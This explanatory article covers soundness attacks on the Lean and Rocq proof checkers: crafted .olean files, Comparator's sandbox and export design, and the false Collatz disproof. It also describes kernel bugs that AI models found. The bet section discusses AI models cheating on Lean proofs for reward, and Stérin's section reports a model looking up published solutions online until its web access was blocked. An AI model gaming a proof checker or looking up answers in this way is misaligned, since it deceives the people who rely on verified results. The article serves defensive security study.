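When Lean compiles a source file, it stores the declarations in an .olean file, which is an image of the objects in memory. To import the file, Lean maps it into its address space and follows the pointers it contains. Even a large library loads quickly this way, but Lean doesn't check that each pointer leads to the right type of object or that the object is well formed. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify read .olean files, so b reached the kernel unchanged. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that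 an attacker could also craft .olean files with invalid pointers or invalid data in strings.

GasStationManager, the developer of SafeVerify, thought that a kernel with native arithmetic should make it robust or leave such computations to compiled code. Hanson doubted that Lean's developers would want to sanitize every declaration before it reached the kernel, because this would be slower. Henrik Böving, who wrote Comparator at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, called the natural numbers "a red herring". He argued that a crafted file could do similar damage with pointers to the wrong part of memory, and that the kernel cannot guard every pointer it follows. In ordinary software, getting chosen data into a program's memory is a large part of an attack that runs arbitrary code. Böving thought the only consistent defence was not to load .olean files. He suspected that nobody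 had yet carried out such an attack because few people in the Lean community had both the skill and the motivation.

GasStationManager then asked how anyone could define "well-formed". Böving answered that an object is well formed if it is built from the constructors of the safe Lean language. This requires more than valid pointers, because constructors also compute data that the kernel uses later. For example, each expression contains a hash code, a short fingerprint of its contents. If two expressions have different hash codes, the kernel can treat them as different without comparing them. Böving was almost willing to bet that somebody could build an expression with a false hash code that misled the kernel. Nobody in Hanson's thread produced one. A false hash code would most obviously make the kernel reject good proofs, so it's uncertain whether it could also make the kernel accept a false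 theorem.

Within six hours, SafeVerify's developer closed the route that Hanson had used. The tool was already supposed to ban unsafe definitions, but it looked for them only after the replay, which had skipped them. It therefore found none, even though the proof still contained an object that one of them had produced. The old version was silently repairing input that it should have rejected. SafeVerify now looks for unsafe definitions before the replay and stops if it finds one. This catches Hanson's file, but the tool still loads .olean files without validating them, so Böving's broader objection still applies.

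### The export format

The other route to the kernel uses a text file. The program lean4export reads compiled declarations and writes them in Lean's export format. *Export format*, a chapter of the online book *Type Checking in Lean 4*, calls this "a complete exit from the Lean ecosystem", because software that shares no code with Lean can then check the file.

The format has four types of entry:

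- Names are built up from their parts, so *Nat.zero* is *Nat* followed by *zero*.
- Levels number the layers of types. In Lean every type itself has a type, one layer up, and the levels prevent a type from containing itself.
- Expressions include variables, constants, functions and applications of functions.
- Declarations combine a name, its level parameters, a type and usually a value. In a theorem, the type is the statement and the value is the proof.

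Entries refer to earlier ones by number. The following sample, from Reservoir's *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4*, uses an older version of the format to encode the expression "let x be the natural number zero; return x".

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 #NS 0 x | Name 1 is *x* (0 is the empty name) |
| 2 #NS 0 Nat | Name 2 is *Nat* |
| 0 #EC 2 | Expression 0 is the constant *Nat* |
| 3 #NS 2 zero | Name 3 is *Nat.zero* |
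| 1 #EC 3 | Expression 1 is the constant *Nat.zero* |
| 2 #EV 0 | Expression 2 is the innermost bound variable |
| 3 #EZ 1 0 1 2 | Expression 3 is a "let" with name 1, type 0, value 1 and body 2 |

Levels have their own lines. In an early specification, also called *export format*, level 0 is given, and a line marked #US creates the next level above an existing one. That version separates fields with spaces, so a name containing a space would be ambiguous. The current version writes each entry as a line of JSON. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) describes the new format as one "that safely encodes strings".

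The file stores a number as a row of digits. For Hanson's b, the exporter wrote 4294967296, which is 2³². The program reading the file built an ordinary natural number from these digits. Since 2³² is less than 2⁶³ − 1, b ≤ M was now true, and the kernel rejected the proof that it was false. Hash codes are equally safe with the text format, because the constructors recalculate them.

Under the strict LangSec rule, the exporter should have rejected b instead of turning it into a different number. The substitution does no harm here because every step after the export uses only the new number. In SafeVerify's case, however, the replay removed the unsafe definition but left its product in the proof.

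Text exports are large. In Breitner's thread, Hanson reported that the export of one small lemma about addition, with the definitions it depends on, was 572 lines long. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists the export of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, at 112.1 million lines and 5.9 gigabytes. The fastest checker listed there takes 63 seconds to check it, so size alone is not a serious obstacle to checking text.

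Some of the format's fields contain information that a checker could work out from the rest, so it is not quite a minimal input language. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a Rust checker that derives two such properties of data types "instead of trusting those export fields". Programs may also read the format differently. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "level-index-out-of-order"* is a six-line file that numbers its levels out of order, which the specification allows. The official kernel accepts the file, the Rust checker nanoda gives no verdict, and a checker named still-nanoda rejects it. This parser differential errs on the safe side, since the stricter programs fail to accept a valid file. The export also does not protect against a kernel that applies a rule wrongly to well-formed input, as Lean's users learned in July 2026.

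### How Comparator works

The user gives Comparator a trusted challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves out the proof, and an untrusted solution file. The user also lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. As Reservoir's *Comparator* sets out, the program then takes these steps:

1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox, which may read the whole file system but write only to the project's build directory and to /dev, the directory for devices.
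2. It runs lean4export on the compiled challenge in a tighter sandbox, which can't write to the build directory either.
3. It compiles and exports the solution under the same restrictions.
4. It checks that every declaration used in the theorem's statement is the same in the challenge and the solution.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It sends the solution's declarations through Lean's kernel and, if the user has asked for this, through nanoda as well.

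The sandboxes are necessary because compiling a Lean file runs its metaprograms, which could otherwise alter the challenge or attack the user's computer. The exporter also needs a sandbox because it still has to load an .olean file and follow its pointers. If a crafted file takes complete control of the exporter, the attacker can make it write any text, but Comparator still compares the statements in that text and sends the proof through the kernel. The attacker therefore gains no more than they would by writing the text by hand.

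Comparing only the displayed text of two statements would miss Rute's redefined addition, which looks right on the screen. The underlying expressions do differ, because the plus sign in the solution refers to another definition. But even identical expressions can differ in meaning. In Limperg's thread, Adam Topaz pointed out that a metaprogram could delete a structure from the environment and replace it with a bad one of the same name. Comparator therefore compares the declarations behind the symbols, and always includes those that the kernel treats specially.

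Lean's kernel runs inside the Comparator process, without a sandbox. According to Reservoir's page, this is safe because the worst remaining danger is an input that makes the kernel accept a bad proof, and such an input would work just as well in a separate process. This argument is reasonable if well-formed objects can't make the kernel corrupt memory. Böving would have preferred a separate process, but Lean's memory management made that difficult. He planned to run nanoda in a separate process with even fewer permissions.

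Comparator's guarantee holds only if the challenge and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox works, and the kernel is correct. With nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct. A Linux tool called landrun provides the sandbox. The recommended command also blocks local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. This works around a weakness in landrun that, according to the documentation, Linux 7.1 will fix.

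The user must also not have compiled the solution before the check, since its code could have changed the challenge file. Boris Alexeev, who used AI on problems posed by Paul Erdős, objected in Rute's *Does anyone use Comparator?* (2025) that he often works on parts of a solution for a long time and has probably compiled it already. Rute replied that people can compile as much as they like if they keep the challenge somewhere safe and run the final check on a fresh machine. He thought Comparator was worth using even without this precaution, because only very sophisticated attacks would succeed.

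Some challenges ask the solver to supply a definition as well as a proof. A challenge might ask for a statement S and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when S is, in the hope that S will be "true" or "false". A solver can define S as the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the proof trivial. The names, types and axioms all match, so Comparator accepts the solution. Its documentation therefore requires an additional check of such answers, possibly by a person. The proof is correct but the condition is too easy to meet, as with a weak safety policy in proof-carrying code.

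### Honest and malicious proofs

Lean's official documentation distinguishes between two types of proof attempt. An honest attempt aims at a valid proof, though it may contain mistakes and faulty tactics. A malicious one goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. Lean Language Reference puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious class. It recommends a series of checks, each of which guards against more than the one before:

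| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs of the theorem itself and honest mistakes in tactics |
| List of axioms | Catches unfinished proofs in earlier results and axioms added by an author |
| lean4checker | Catches theorems that reached the environment without a kernel check |
| Comparator | Guards against code that changes a statement's meaning or attacks the user's system |

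The documentation calls Comparator the "gold standard", but considers it necessary only for high-risk uses such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards.

Vlad Tsyrklevich questioned whether even this was needed. He wrote in Hanson's thread that AI companies care whether their models cheat, but he saw no reason for the average person who formalizes mathematics to care. He was more worried about his own computer. Reading a Lean proof properly requires opening it in an editor, which runs the author's code, so an attacker could target the people who review contributions to Mathlib. Böving agreed that the concern was fair and mentioned that Comparator's sandbox blocks network access. But the sandbox protects only people who run Comparator, and Tsyrklevich wanted the same protection built into the editor.

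Böving justified the need for Comparator by pointing to automated competitions with rewards on a blockchain, and admitted that the tool was also "a bit of a marketing thing". When someone claims online that a simple trick shows Lean to be deeply flawed, the developers want to point to a judge on which the trick doesn't work. The existing market was small. Vadim Fomin, who runs TheoremMarketplace, said that it used play money because he was not confident that it was robust.

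The case for Comparator is strongest for AI provers, but the computation it needs limits its use in training them. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, had argued in Rute's earlier thread that a full replay suits high-profile results but not an AI system's training loop, where the check has to run very often.

When Rute asked at the end of 2025 who used Comparator, no one who replied named a regular user. Alexeev relied on manual checks or on a script he called "definitely easily exploitable". Thomas Zhu said his team had used neither Comparator nor SafeVerify for the AI prover Seed-Prover. Several programs have since adopted Comparator. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* describes a tool that grades students' Lean homework and confirms its verdicts through Comparator, and AXLE's *comparator* offers it to programmers as a slower, more thorough alternative to AXLE's standard proof check.

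### Rocq's alternative

Böving suspected that similar tricks would work on Rocq's kernel, which is written in OCaml and, like Lean's, assumes that its objects were built by constructors. Rocq has a separate checker for compiled libraries, which reports failure when it finds corrupted content, according to Arch Linux's *rocqchk*. The checker's source code shows a way to validate a binary format without moving to text.

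The compiled .vo files store OCaml objects as a stream of bytes. The checker has its own parser for them, published in *package coq-core*. The parser first builds a model of memory, a table in which each block has a tag and a list of fields. A pointer in the model is a position in this table, and looking up a position outside it causes an error instead of reading other memory. A separate function then turns the finished model into real OCaml objects, and stops if it finds a pointer to program code.

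A validator works on the model, so it can reject a file before any of the objects exist. The source in Coq Development Team's *package coq-core* shows that it compares the data's tags, numbers of fields and basic types with a description of the permitted values. The description, in Rocq Prover's *package rocq-runtime*, covers 21 kinds of term and forbids two, which are placeholders for unfinished parts of a proof and should not appear in a compiled file. In LangSec terms, the description is a grammar and the validator is a recognizer. The .olean files have no such recognizer.

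The grammar has gaps. It marks some parts of the file as "Any", which Rocq Prover's *Module Coq_checklib.Values* defines as "A value that we won't check", although the declarations themselves are in a part that the validator does check. The grammar also describes mainly the shape of the data, so it allows any integer for a bound variable, even a negative one, and later code has to deal with numbers that make no sense. Some sets are stored in tables indexed by hash code, and the validator requires only that the code be an integer and doesn't recalculate the hash. A false hash code of the type Böving had in mind would therefore pass validation, though later code might still catch it or never rely on it. The developers also maintain the grammar by hand, with a comment in its source file as a reminder to update it whenever the kernel's data types change.

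Both methods stop an attacker from placing arbitrary pointers in the kernel's memory. The validator enforces only the conditions written into its description, whereas rebuilding objects through constructors restores everything the constructors guarantee, even conditions that nobody has listed. For example, if Lean validated its .olean files with a description that required only an integer, Hanson's number b would pass, because a negative integer is still an integer. To reject b, the description would also have to require that a natural number not be negative.

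## The false Collatz disproof of July 2026 and the repairs that followed

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Every number tried so far does. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a co-author of the verified proof checker Candle, published a repository with a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no *sorry*, the word that marks an unfinished step in Lean, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. The disproof relied on a soundness bug, so the conjecture remains open.

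skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from de Moura's postmortem. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a small proof of False and opened issue #14576. An hour later the developers pushed a fix, which Joachim Breitner reviewed and suggested improvements to. Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the bug worked even against Comparator. In that respect it was worse than Hanson's malformed number, which the text export had turned into an ordinary one. Kumar's proof still worked after the export because it contained nothing that was not allowed in the format, and the bug was that the kernel had failed to apply one of its own rules.

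### How the kernel checks a nested type

Lean users define most types by listing constructors, the basic ways to build a value. The type of natural numbers has two constructors, because a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Types defined this way are called inductive types. For each one, the kernel generates a recursor, a function that expresses proof by induction over the type, and rules for computing with it.

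The kernel can't accept every list of constructors, because some would make False provable. Suppose a type T had a single constructor, mk, that took a function from T to False. Define a function f that takes a value x of T, finds the g for which x = mk(g), and returns g(x). Since g(x) is a proof of False, f is a function from T to False. Then mk(f) is a value of T, and f(mk(f)) is a proof of False. According to *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*, the kernel prevents this by checking that no constructor takes an argument in which the new type occurs "non-positively", which roughly means to the left of a function arrow.

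The rule is harder to apply when the new type sits inside another one. A tree whose nodes may have any number of branches needs only one constructor, *node*, which takes a list of trees. (A leaf is a node with an empty list.) This type is nested, because Tree occurs inside List, which somebody defined earlier for arbitrary contents. To find out how Tree is used, the kernel has to look into the definition of List. It does so by writing out a special version of List that can contain only trees:

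| Type | Constructors in the user's definition | Constructors after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | *node* takes a List of Trees | *node* takes a TreeList |
| TreeList | | *nil* takes nothing; *cons* takes a Tree and a TreeList |

The rewritten types refer to each other but are no longer nested, so the kernel can apply its normal checks to them. If they pass, the kernel converts everything back to the original form and adds that to the environment, so TreeList exists only during the check.

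### The argument that disappeared

Suppose a container called Box has two parameters, a type A and a natural number n. Its only constructor takes one value of type A and doesn't mention n. Lean allows this, and n is called a phantom parameter. If a constructor of Tree takes a "Box Tree 7", the kernel writes out the special version of Box as a type whose constructor takes one Tree. The 7 no longer appears, because Box's constructor doesn't mention n.

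If somebody writes a truth value where the 7 should be, the definition of Tree makes no sense and the kernel should reject it. But the rewritten types are the same as before and pass every check. The kernel then restores the original form, including the truth value, and treats it as correct. The fix makes the kernel type-check these arguments as well.

LangSec requires a program to use only what its recognizer has checked. Lean's kernel checked the rewritten types but stored the original ones, much as Android's installer verified one reading of an archive and unpacked another. The bug did not involve byte-level parsing, so a better grammar for the export format would not have helped. The rule has to apply to each internal representation the kernel produces while checking a proof.

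Lean's front end, which translates source text into expressions for the kernel, already checked these arguments, so an ordinary source file could not trigger the bug. However, a metaprogram can bypass this check by sending a declaration directly to the kernel.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. Still, it is fair to ask why the procedure behind this bug is in the kernel. The rewriting and restoring exist so that users can define types like Tree conveniently. A kernel with a smaller input language would accept only non-nested types and leave the conversion to untrusted code. Lean's users would lose no expressive power if that code could rebuild the nested type from the simpler ones, although doing this well is a substantial project.

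### One proof for two kernels

Nanoda did type-check the argument that Lean's kernel ignored, but it had a different fault in how it handled projections. A structure is an inductive type with one constructor, such as a pair, and its fields are numbered. A projection in a Lean expression consists of a structure name, a field number and a value, and it stands for that field of the value. It makes sense only if the value belongs to the named structure, but older versions of nanoda did not check the name.

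Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes how the proof combined the two bugs. In the position that Lean's kernel never checked, the proof placed a projection that named one structure, C, but was applied to a value of an unrelated structure, W. Lean's kernel accepted the definition because it ignored the position, and nanoda accepted it because it ignored the structure's name. The resulting type allowed a proof of False that used no axioms, so a list of axioms would have shown nothing unusual.

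VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* classifies the fault as type confusion, in which a program treats data of one type as another, and rates its severity at 6.8 out of 10. According to this advisory, the published proof also contained two different expressions padded to have the same hash code and approximate depth, which defeated the kernel's caching. Böving had worried in January about expressions with false hash codes, but these codes were genuine, so recalculating them after the export made no difference.

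Two statements in the advisory need correcting. It attributes the missing comparison of names to Lean's kernel, but de Moura attributes it to nanoda. De Moura's account fits the repair better. Lean 4.32.2 only began to type-check the ignored argument, and that was enough to reject the proof, so the kernel's type check must already have been able to catch the mismatched projection. The advisory also says that exploitation requires running a metaprogram in the Lean process. A metaprogram is the easiest way to produce the Arena's test, a text file of about 1,100 lines, but Lean 4.28.0 accepts that file without running any of the attacker's code.

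### What a second kernel adds

In March 2026 de Moura had argued for using independent kernels to protect against bugs in any one of them. After the false Collatz disproof, he said the method still worked because the attack had needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. He added that users who rely on the method need current versions of both implementations.

Let F₁ be the set of bogus proofs that the first kernel accepts and F₂ the set that the second accepts. Someone who requires both kernels to accept a proof is exposed only to bogus proofs in F₁ ∩ F₂. This greatly reduces the risk from honest mistakes. If a random faulty proof gets past one kernel with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, and the two events are independent, it gets past both with probability p₁p₂. But an attacker chooses proofs deliberately and needs only one in F₁ ∩ F₂.

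The phantom parameter made such a proof unusually easy to construct. Lean's kernel ignored the contents of that position, so only the other checker guarded it, and an attacker could fill it with anything that checker would wrongly accept. According to Lean's own notice, one can write proofs that exploit the kernel's bug together with any suitable bug in an external checker.

The second bug was also already known. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and nanoda's author had fixed it a week before Gopinathan opened the Lean issue. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that his AI model had seen the report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available. Nanoda would have rejected the disproof only for users who had installed the week-old fix.

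Lean4lean fared worse than nanoda on the kernel's own bug. Although it is a separate program in a different language, its treatment of inductive types was ported from the official kernel and lacked the same check. This is awkward because lean4lean is the project that aims to prove a Lean checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reported that verification had already exposed one soundness bug, which the developers fixed. But the proof had not reached nested inductive types, so that part of the port was no more reliable than the original. The Arena's results show that lean4lean now rejects the test.

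### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner's Lean Kernel Arena runs many checkers on the same collection of exported proofs. Some of the proofs are valid, some are invalid, and others are corner cases where either verdict is acceptable. A checker may decline a test that uses features it doesn't support. The arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and last by how quickly they check Mathlib.

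By late November 2026 the table had 36 entries in 14 programming languages, including Haskell, COBOL, Fortran, TeX and x86 assembly. The entries are less varied than these numbers suggest, because some are variants of one program and others descend from nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes one such descendant, an experiment that saves time by not comparing the types of proofs when it compares two larger expressions. A fork like this inherits any bugs in the code its author leaves unchanged.

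The invalid proofs are the more useful part of the collection, because many of them test for a bug that a real checker once had. There were 49 on the sonanoda page in June and 97 by late November. Two of the June tests are proofs of False that nanoda used to accept. In one, nanoda compared two universe levels incorrectly. In the other, the exported file supplied its own rules for computing with the natural numbers. A checker should build these rules itself and compare them with the file's, but nanoda accidentally compared the file's rules with themselves, so any rules passed. The export format didn't need to contain these rules, and a smaller input language without them would have prevented the bug.

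Another test, constlevels, covers a bug in Lean's kernel, which assumed that it could always replace a constant with its definition. If the constant had the wrong number of level parameters, the replacement failed and the kernel corrupted its own memory. Comparator runs this kernel without a sandbox, on the view that a crafted input can at worst make it accept a bad proof. The test suggests that moving to text did not fully justify that view, because a file in which every line is well formed still put the kernel in a weird state by Dullien's strict definition.

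The Arena turns each known disagreement between checkers into a test for every later checker, though no collection of tests can show that two checkers accept the same proofs. In late November, nearly four months after the fix, one entry, metalean-fast, still accepted the test made from the Collatz bug. The official kernel, by then at version 4.35.0, rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones.

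### Twelve changes in one release

Six days before Gopinathan's report, the developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) announced the repair on 22 July. The bug concerned free variables. When a mathematician writes "let x be a proof of A" and reasons about x, x is free until the end of the argument, where the assumption becomes a hypothesis of the result. A finished definition must have no free variables. The kernel enforced this for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose values Lean hides from later reasoning. A metaprogram could therefore store a free variable of type False as the value of an opaque constant, which was then a proof of False that depended on no stated assumption.

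Comparator stops this attack because the export format has an entry for bound variables but none for free ones. The bad object can't be expressed in the format, so nobody has to remember to check for it. This is perhaps the clearest success of a minimal input language in Lean's history. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* records the bug in the public register of vulnerabilities, though it gives 4.32.2 as the first repaired version, while Lean's notes give 4.32.1.

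After the Collatz disproof the developers went through the kernel more widely. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), dated 10 August, list twelve kernel changes, including the two from July:

| Change | What it does | Soundness bug? | Comparator users affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| #14577 | Type-checks arguments to phantom parameters | Yes | Yes |
| #14613 | Recognizes levels that may turn out to be Prop | Yes | Yes |
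| #14498 | Rejects free variables in opaque values | Yes | No |
| #14609 | Repairs the module system | Yes | No |
| #14616 | Rejects names containing "_nested" | Yes | No |
| #14607 | Adds more checks against free variables | Possibly | No |
| #14608 | Checks level parameters in recursive definitions | None known; concerns only "partial" and "unsafe" code | |
| #14615 | Normalizes levels more fully in inductive types | No | |
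| #14621 | Hardens the treatment of nested types | Listed as hardening | |
| #14631 | Compares structure names when comparing projections | Listed as hardening | |
| #14632 | Checks more invariants explicitly | Listed as hardening | |
| #14633 | Checks the types of local variables sooner | Listed as hardening | |

The text format stopped three of the five acknowledged soundness bugs, and also the possible sixth, even though its designers did not have these bugs in mind. The two it let through were faults in how the kernel applied the rules of the logic, and the release notes refer users to nanoda for a second check against those.

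The second of these, #14613, involves Prop, the lowest of Lean's levels, which contains the propositions. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a function must not give different results for them. An older Arena test, which Anthony Wang found using the AI prover Aristotle, defines a type with two values, *tt* and *ff*, at a level u that the user may choose later. If u is 0, the type is a proposition and *tt* equals *ff*. If the kernel still allows a function that sends *tt* to True and *ff* to False, then True equals False. To prevent this, the kernel must detect every level expression that might become 0, including complicated ones that don't look like 0.

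The bug behind #14616 was instead a name clash. To check nested types, the kernel creates auxiliary types, and it gave them names containing the component "_nested", drawn from the same set of names that users can give their own declarations. One such name, "_nested.All_1", appears in a kernel error message that Marquet-Wagner (2024) posted while investigating a different problem. An attacker could give a declaration a name that clashed with the kernel's internal one.

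The same pattern occurs in SQL injection, where a database runs part of a visitor's name as a command because the name and the command arrive in one string. Lean's repair reserves the word and rejects any declaration that uses it, which works as long as the list of reserved words is complete. A sturdier design would give internal names their own data type, which no input could produce, so the check would be unnecessary.

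### The faults that OpenAI's models found

On 21 August the developers published another patch. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) describe three more ways to prove False. Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), from 14 September, credit all three to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI and the company's internal models. With the five in the table, that makes eight acknowledged soundness faults repaired in about a month.

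The first fault involved a cache. While checking a proof, the kernel must constantly decide whether two expressions are equal by computation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Its test is sound, so it never declares different expressions equal, but it is incomplete and sometimes misses a real equality. It may therefore find that v₀ equals v₁ and v₁ equals v₂ but fail to find that v₀ equals v₂. This is harmless on its own, because a missed equality can only lead to a rejection. To save time, however, the kernel cached the equalities it found by merging equal expressions into groups. The first two results put v₀ and v₂ in the same group, so the kernel accepted them as equal when its test alone would not have.

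Both answers are defensible, but the kernel returned different ones for the same question at different times. A crafted input exploited this to obtain a recursor whose type and computation rule disagreed, then derived False from the mismatch. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits using this method, and nanoda caught both. In LangSec terms, the flaw is a parser differential inside a single program, as in the toy checker whose two pieces of code read "260" differently. The repair stores each answer under the exact pair of expressions, so earlier questions no longer affect later answers. The developers also made the kernel check the recursors it generates, which it had previously installed unchecked.

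The second fault was a permissive default. Because all proofs of a proposition count as equal, the kernel must not let anyone extract data from a proof, so before allowing a projection it checks whether the value's type is a proposition. On malformed input, that calculation could get stuck without producing a universe level, and the function then returned "not a proposition". An attacker could therefore project a data field out of something that served as a proof. The kernel now raises an error when the calculation gets stuck, which matches LangSec's advice to reject malformed input instead of repairing it.

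Lean Kernel Arena keeps several versions of this attack, which show why repairing one step of an exploit may not be enough. The version in *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* needed both the faulty cache and the bad default. *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* reaches the same projection without using the cache, so the first repair alone would not have stopped it. *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* contains no projection, so the guard on projections does not affect it. The code for inductive types also contained its own copy of the faulty check, which the developers had to repair separately.

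Nanoda accepted the bogus proof too, which matters more for the case for independent kernels than the Collatz disproof did. De Moura could answer Kumar's proof by pointing to two unrelated bugs, one of them already fixed. The August exploit passed both kernels through the same mistake, and updating nanoda beforehand would not have helped unless its author had already found that mistake. The developers believe that lean4lean did not have it, so an independent check was still available, though not from nanoda, the checker that Comparator offers.

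The third fault was in the Lean runtime, the code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. The runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object and frees the object when none remain. Enough references made the counter overflow. An attacker could then make the kernel use memory that the runtime had already freed, and extend the corruption into a proof of False. The attack requires a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. A reference occupies eight bytes, so 2³¹ of them fill about 17 GB, which would account for the figure. The runtime now freezes a counter that overflows and never frees the object, a method the developers took from the programming language Koka.

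This last fault shows that the trusted code includes the Lean runtime as well as the kernel. A reader could have examined every line of the kernel's logic and missed the fault. Nanoda was safe because it doesn't use the Lean runtime. Lean4lean aims to become a verified checker written in Lean, but it would still run on that runtime, and a proof about its source code would not cover the runtime's counter.

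According to the 4.34.0 notes, all three attacks require deliberately constructed input and matter for proofs from untrusted sources. The notes also list a change in the same place as the Collatz bug. Since July the kernel had type-checked the arguments that vanish during rewriting, but it still did not check that a new type occurred in them only with its own declared parameters. As with the original bug, the front end already enforced this rule, so only declarations sent directly to the kernel could break it.

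### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed proof would fool Lean's users for a meaningful length of time. One, who works in applied security, bet that it would, and the other, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, bet that it would not. The security researcher wins if somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof within a year that passes Comparator and attracts discussion, for instance because the claimed result is significant. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine the proof and take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in how the theorem is stated.

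The security researcher argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train AI models on tasks that a program can grade, that formal proof is the best such task, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He thinks models may already have cheated with Lean, since it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of their soundness bugs during a deliberate search or came across some of them while trying to earn a reward. His experience in security also makes him doubt any claim that a system has no vulnerabilities left. He cites Rowhammer, an attack that changes bits in memory by exploiting the physics of the chip.

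The metaprogrammer accepts most of this. He expects more soundness bugs and expects AI models to exploit them, but doubts that the resulting proofs would survive two days of expert attention. Lean's metaprogramming gives defenders many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. If someone writes the malformed type from the Collatz disproof back out as source code, the front end reports an error before the kernel receives anything. A file that tampers with Lean's own commands has to call a few distinctive functions, which a text search can find. A proof that passes Comparator also exists as an export file that runs no code, so investigators can examine it safely in a fresh copy of Lean, whatever happened during compilation.

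He worries most about file size. People can audit a small exploit in a small file, but AI models can write a hundred million lines, and a small exploit would be much harder to find in a file that long. He also admits he gave little thought to errors in the trusted statement.

The Collatz disproof supports his side so far. It was reduced to a proof of False three days after publication, but both AI models and people who reviewed the repository could tell that it cheated. However, Kumar was not trying to hide the cheat, and a famous open problem attracts suspicion from the start. The August exploits are a more worrying precedent, because one of them passed both the official kernel and nanoda. The affirmative side of the wager is easier to win because a proof only has to pass Comparator, which can run without nanoda.

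The terms also limit what anyone can learn about Lean's kernel from the outcome. A badly stated theorem would win the bet for the affirmative side even if every checker worked perfectly. If nobody posts a suitable proof within the year, the negative side wins without any test of whether experts could have caught such a proof.

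## Rocq's seven proofs of False and how much a checker must compute

In March 2026, four months before the false Collatz disproof, the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used AI agents to look for soundness bugs in proof checkers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used about 72 hours of compute, and started from experts' tips and lists of past bugs. They produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel, along with some other bugs.

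The task suits an AI agent because nobody has to judge the result. A checker that accepts a proof of False without axioms has a bug. Stérin already knew that the model could write proofs. *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026) reports that in February the model proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in an existing Rocq development, with only the command line and no special instructions. In early runs it went online when it got stuck, so he blocked its web access to stop it from looking up the published solution.

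Stérin's main caveat about the bug search is that the tips for Rocq were more precise than those for Lean. Agents find more bugs when they know where to look, so finding seven in Rocq and none in Lean doesn't show which kernel is more reliable. It doesn't show that Lean's kernel was sound either, because the search missed the bug behind the Collatz disproof, which had been there since at least version 4.28.0. Still, Rocq's kernel does contain two large components that Lean's does not: a guard checker, which decides whether recursive functions terminate, and a module system with its own typing rules. Security advisories credit Stérin and Jonathan Brossard of the firm MOABI jointly with finding two faults in the guard checker, which are probably among the seven.

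### Which recursive functions stop

A recursive function calls itself. In a system where proofs are programs, a function that calls itself for ever can prove anything. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, give a very short example, a function that takes a number and claims to return a proof of False:

boom(x) = boom(x).

The types match, so without a further check boom(0) would count as a proof of False, although it never returns. Another of their examples satisfies inf(1) = S(inf(1)), where S adds one, but no number equals its own successor.

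No program can decide for every function whether it terminates. The guard checker therefore looks for a pattern in the text of the definition: each recursive call must receive a smaller part of one designated argument. A natural number consists of finitely many S's around a zero, so a function that removes at least one S before each call has to stop. Rocq Prover's manual contrasts two ways of defining addition:

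| Definition | Argument declared to shrink | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| add(0, m) = m; add(S p, m) = S(add(p, m)) | First | Accepted |
| wrongplus(n, 0) = n; wrongplus(n, S p) = S(wrongplus(n, p)) | First | Rejected |

Both functions terminate and add correctly. The checker rejects wrongplus because the user declared that its first argument decreases, but that argument stays the same in each recursive call. The checker would accept wrongplus if the user declared the second argument instead.

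Any such pattern excludes some functions that do terminate, so users keep asking for a more permissive one. Tan and Forster trace how the guard checker has changed as a result. Christine Paulin-Mohring wrote the first version in 1994, and Pierre Boutillier relaxed it in 2012. Maxime Dénès tightened it in 2014 because it allowed a proof that contradicted a widely used axiom. Hugo Herbelin tightened it again in 2022, then relaxed it in 2024 to make nested recursive functions easier to write. The checker is now about 1,000 lines of OCaml, and Tan and Forster write that no exact abstract specification of it exists.

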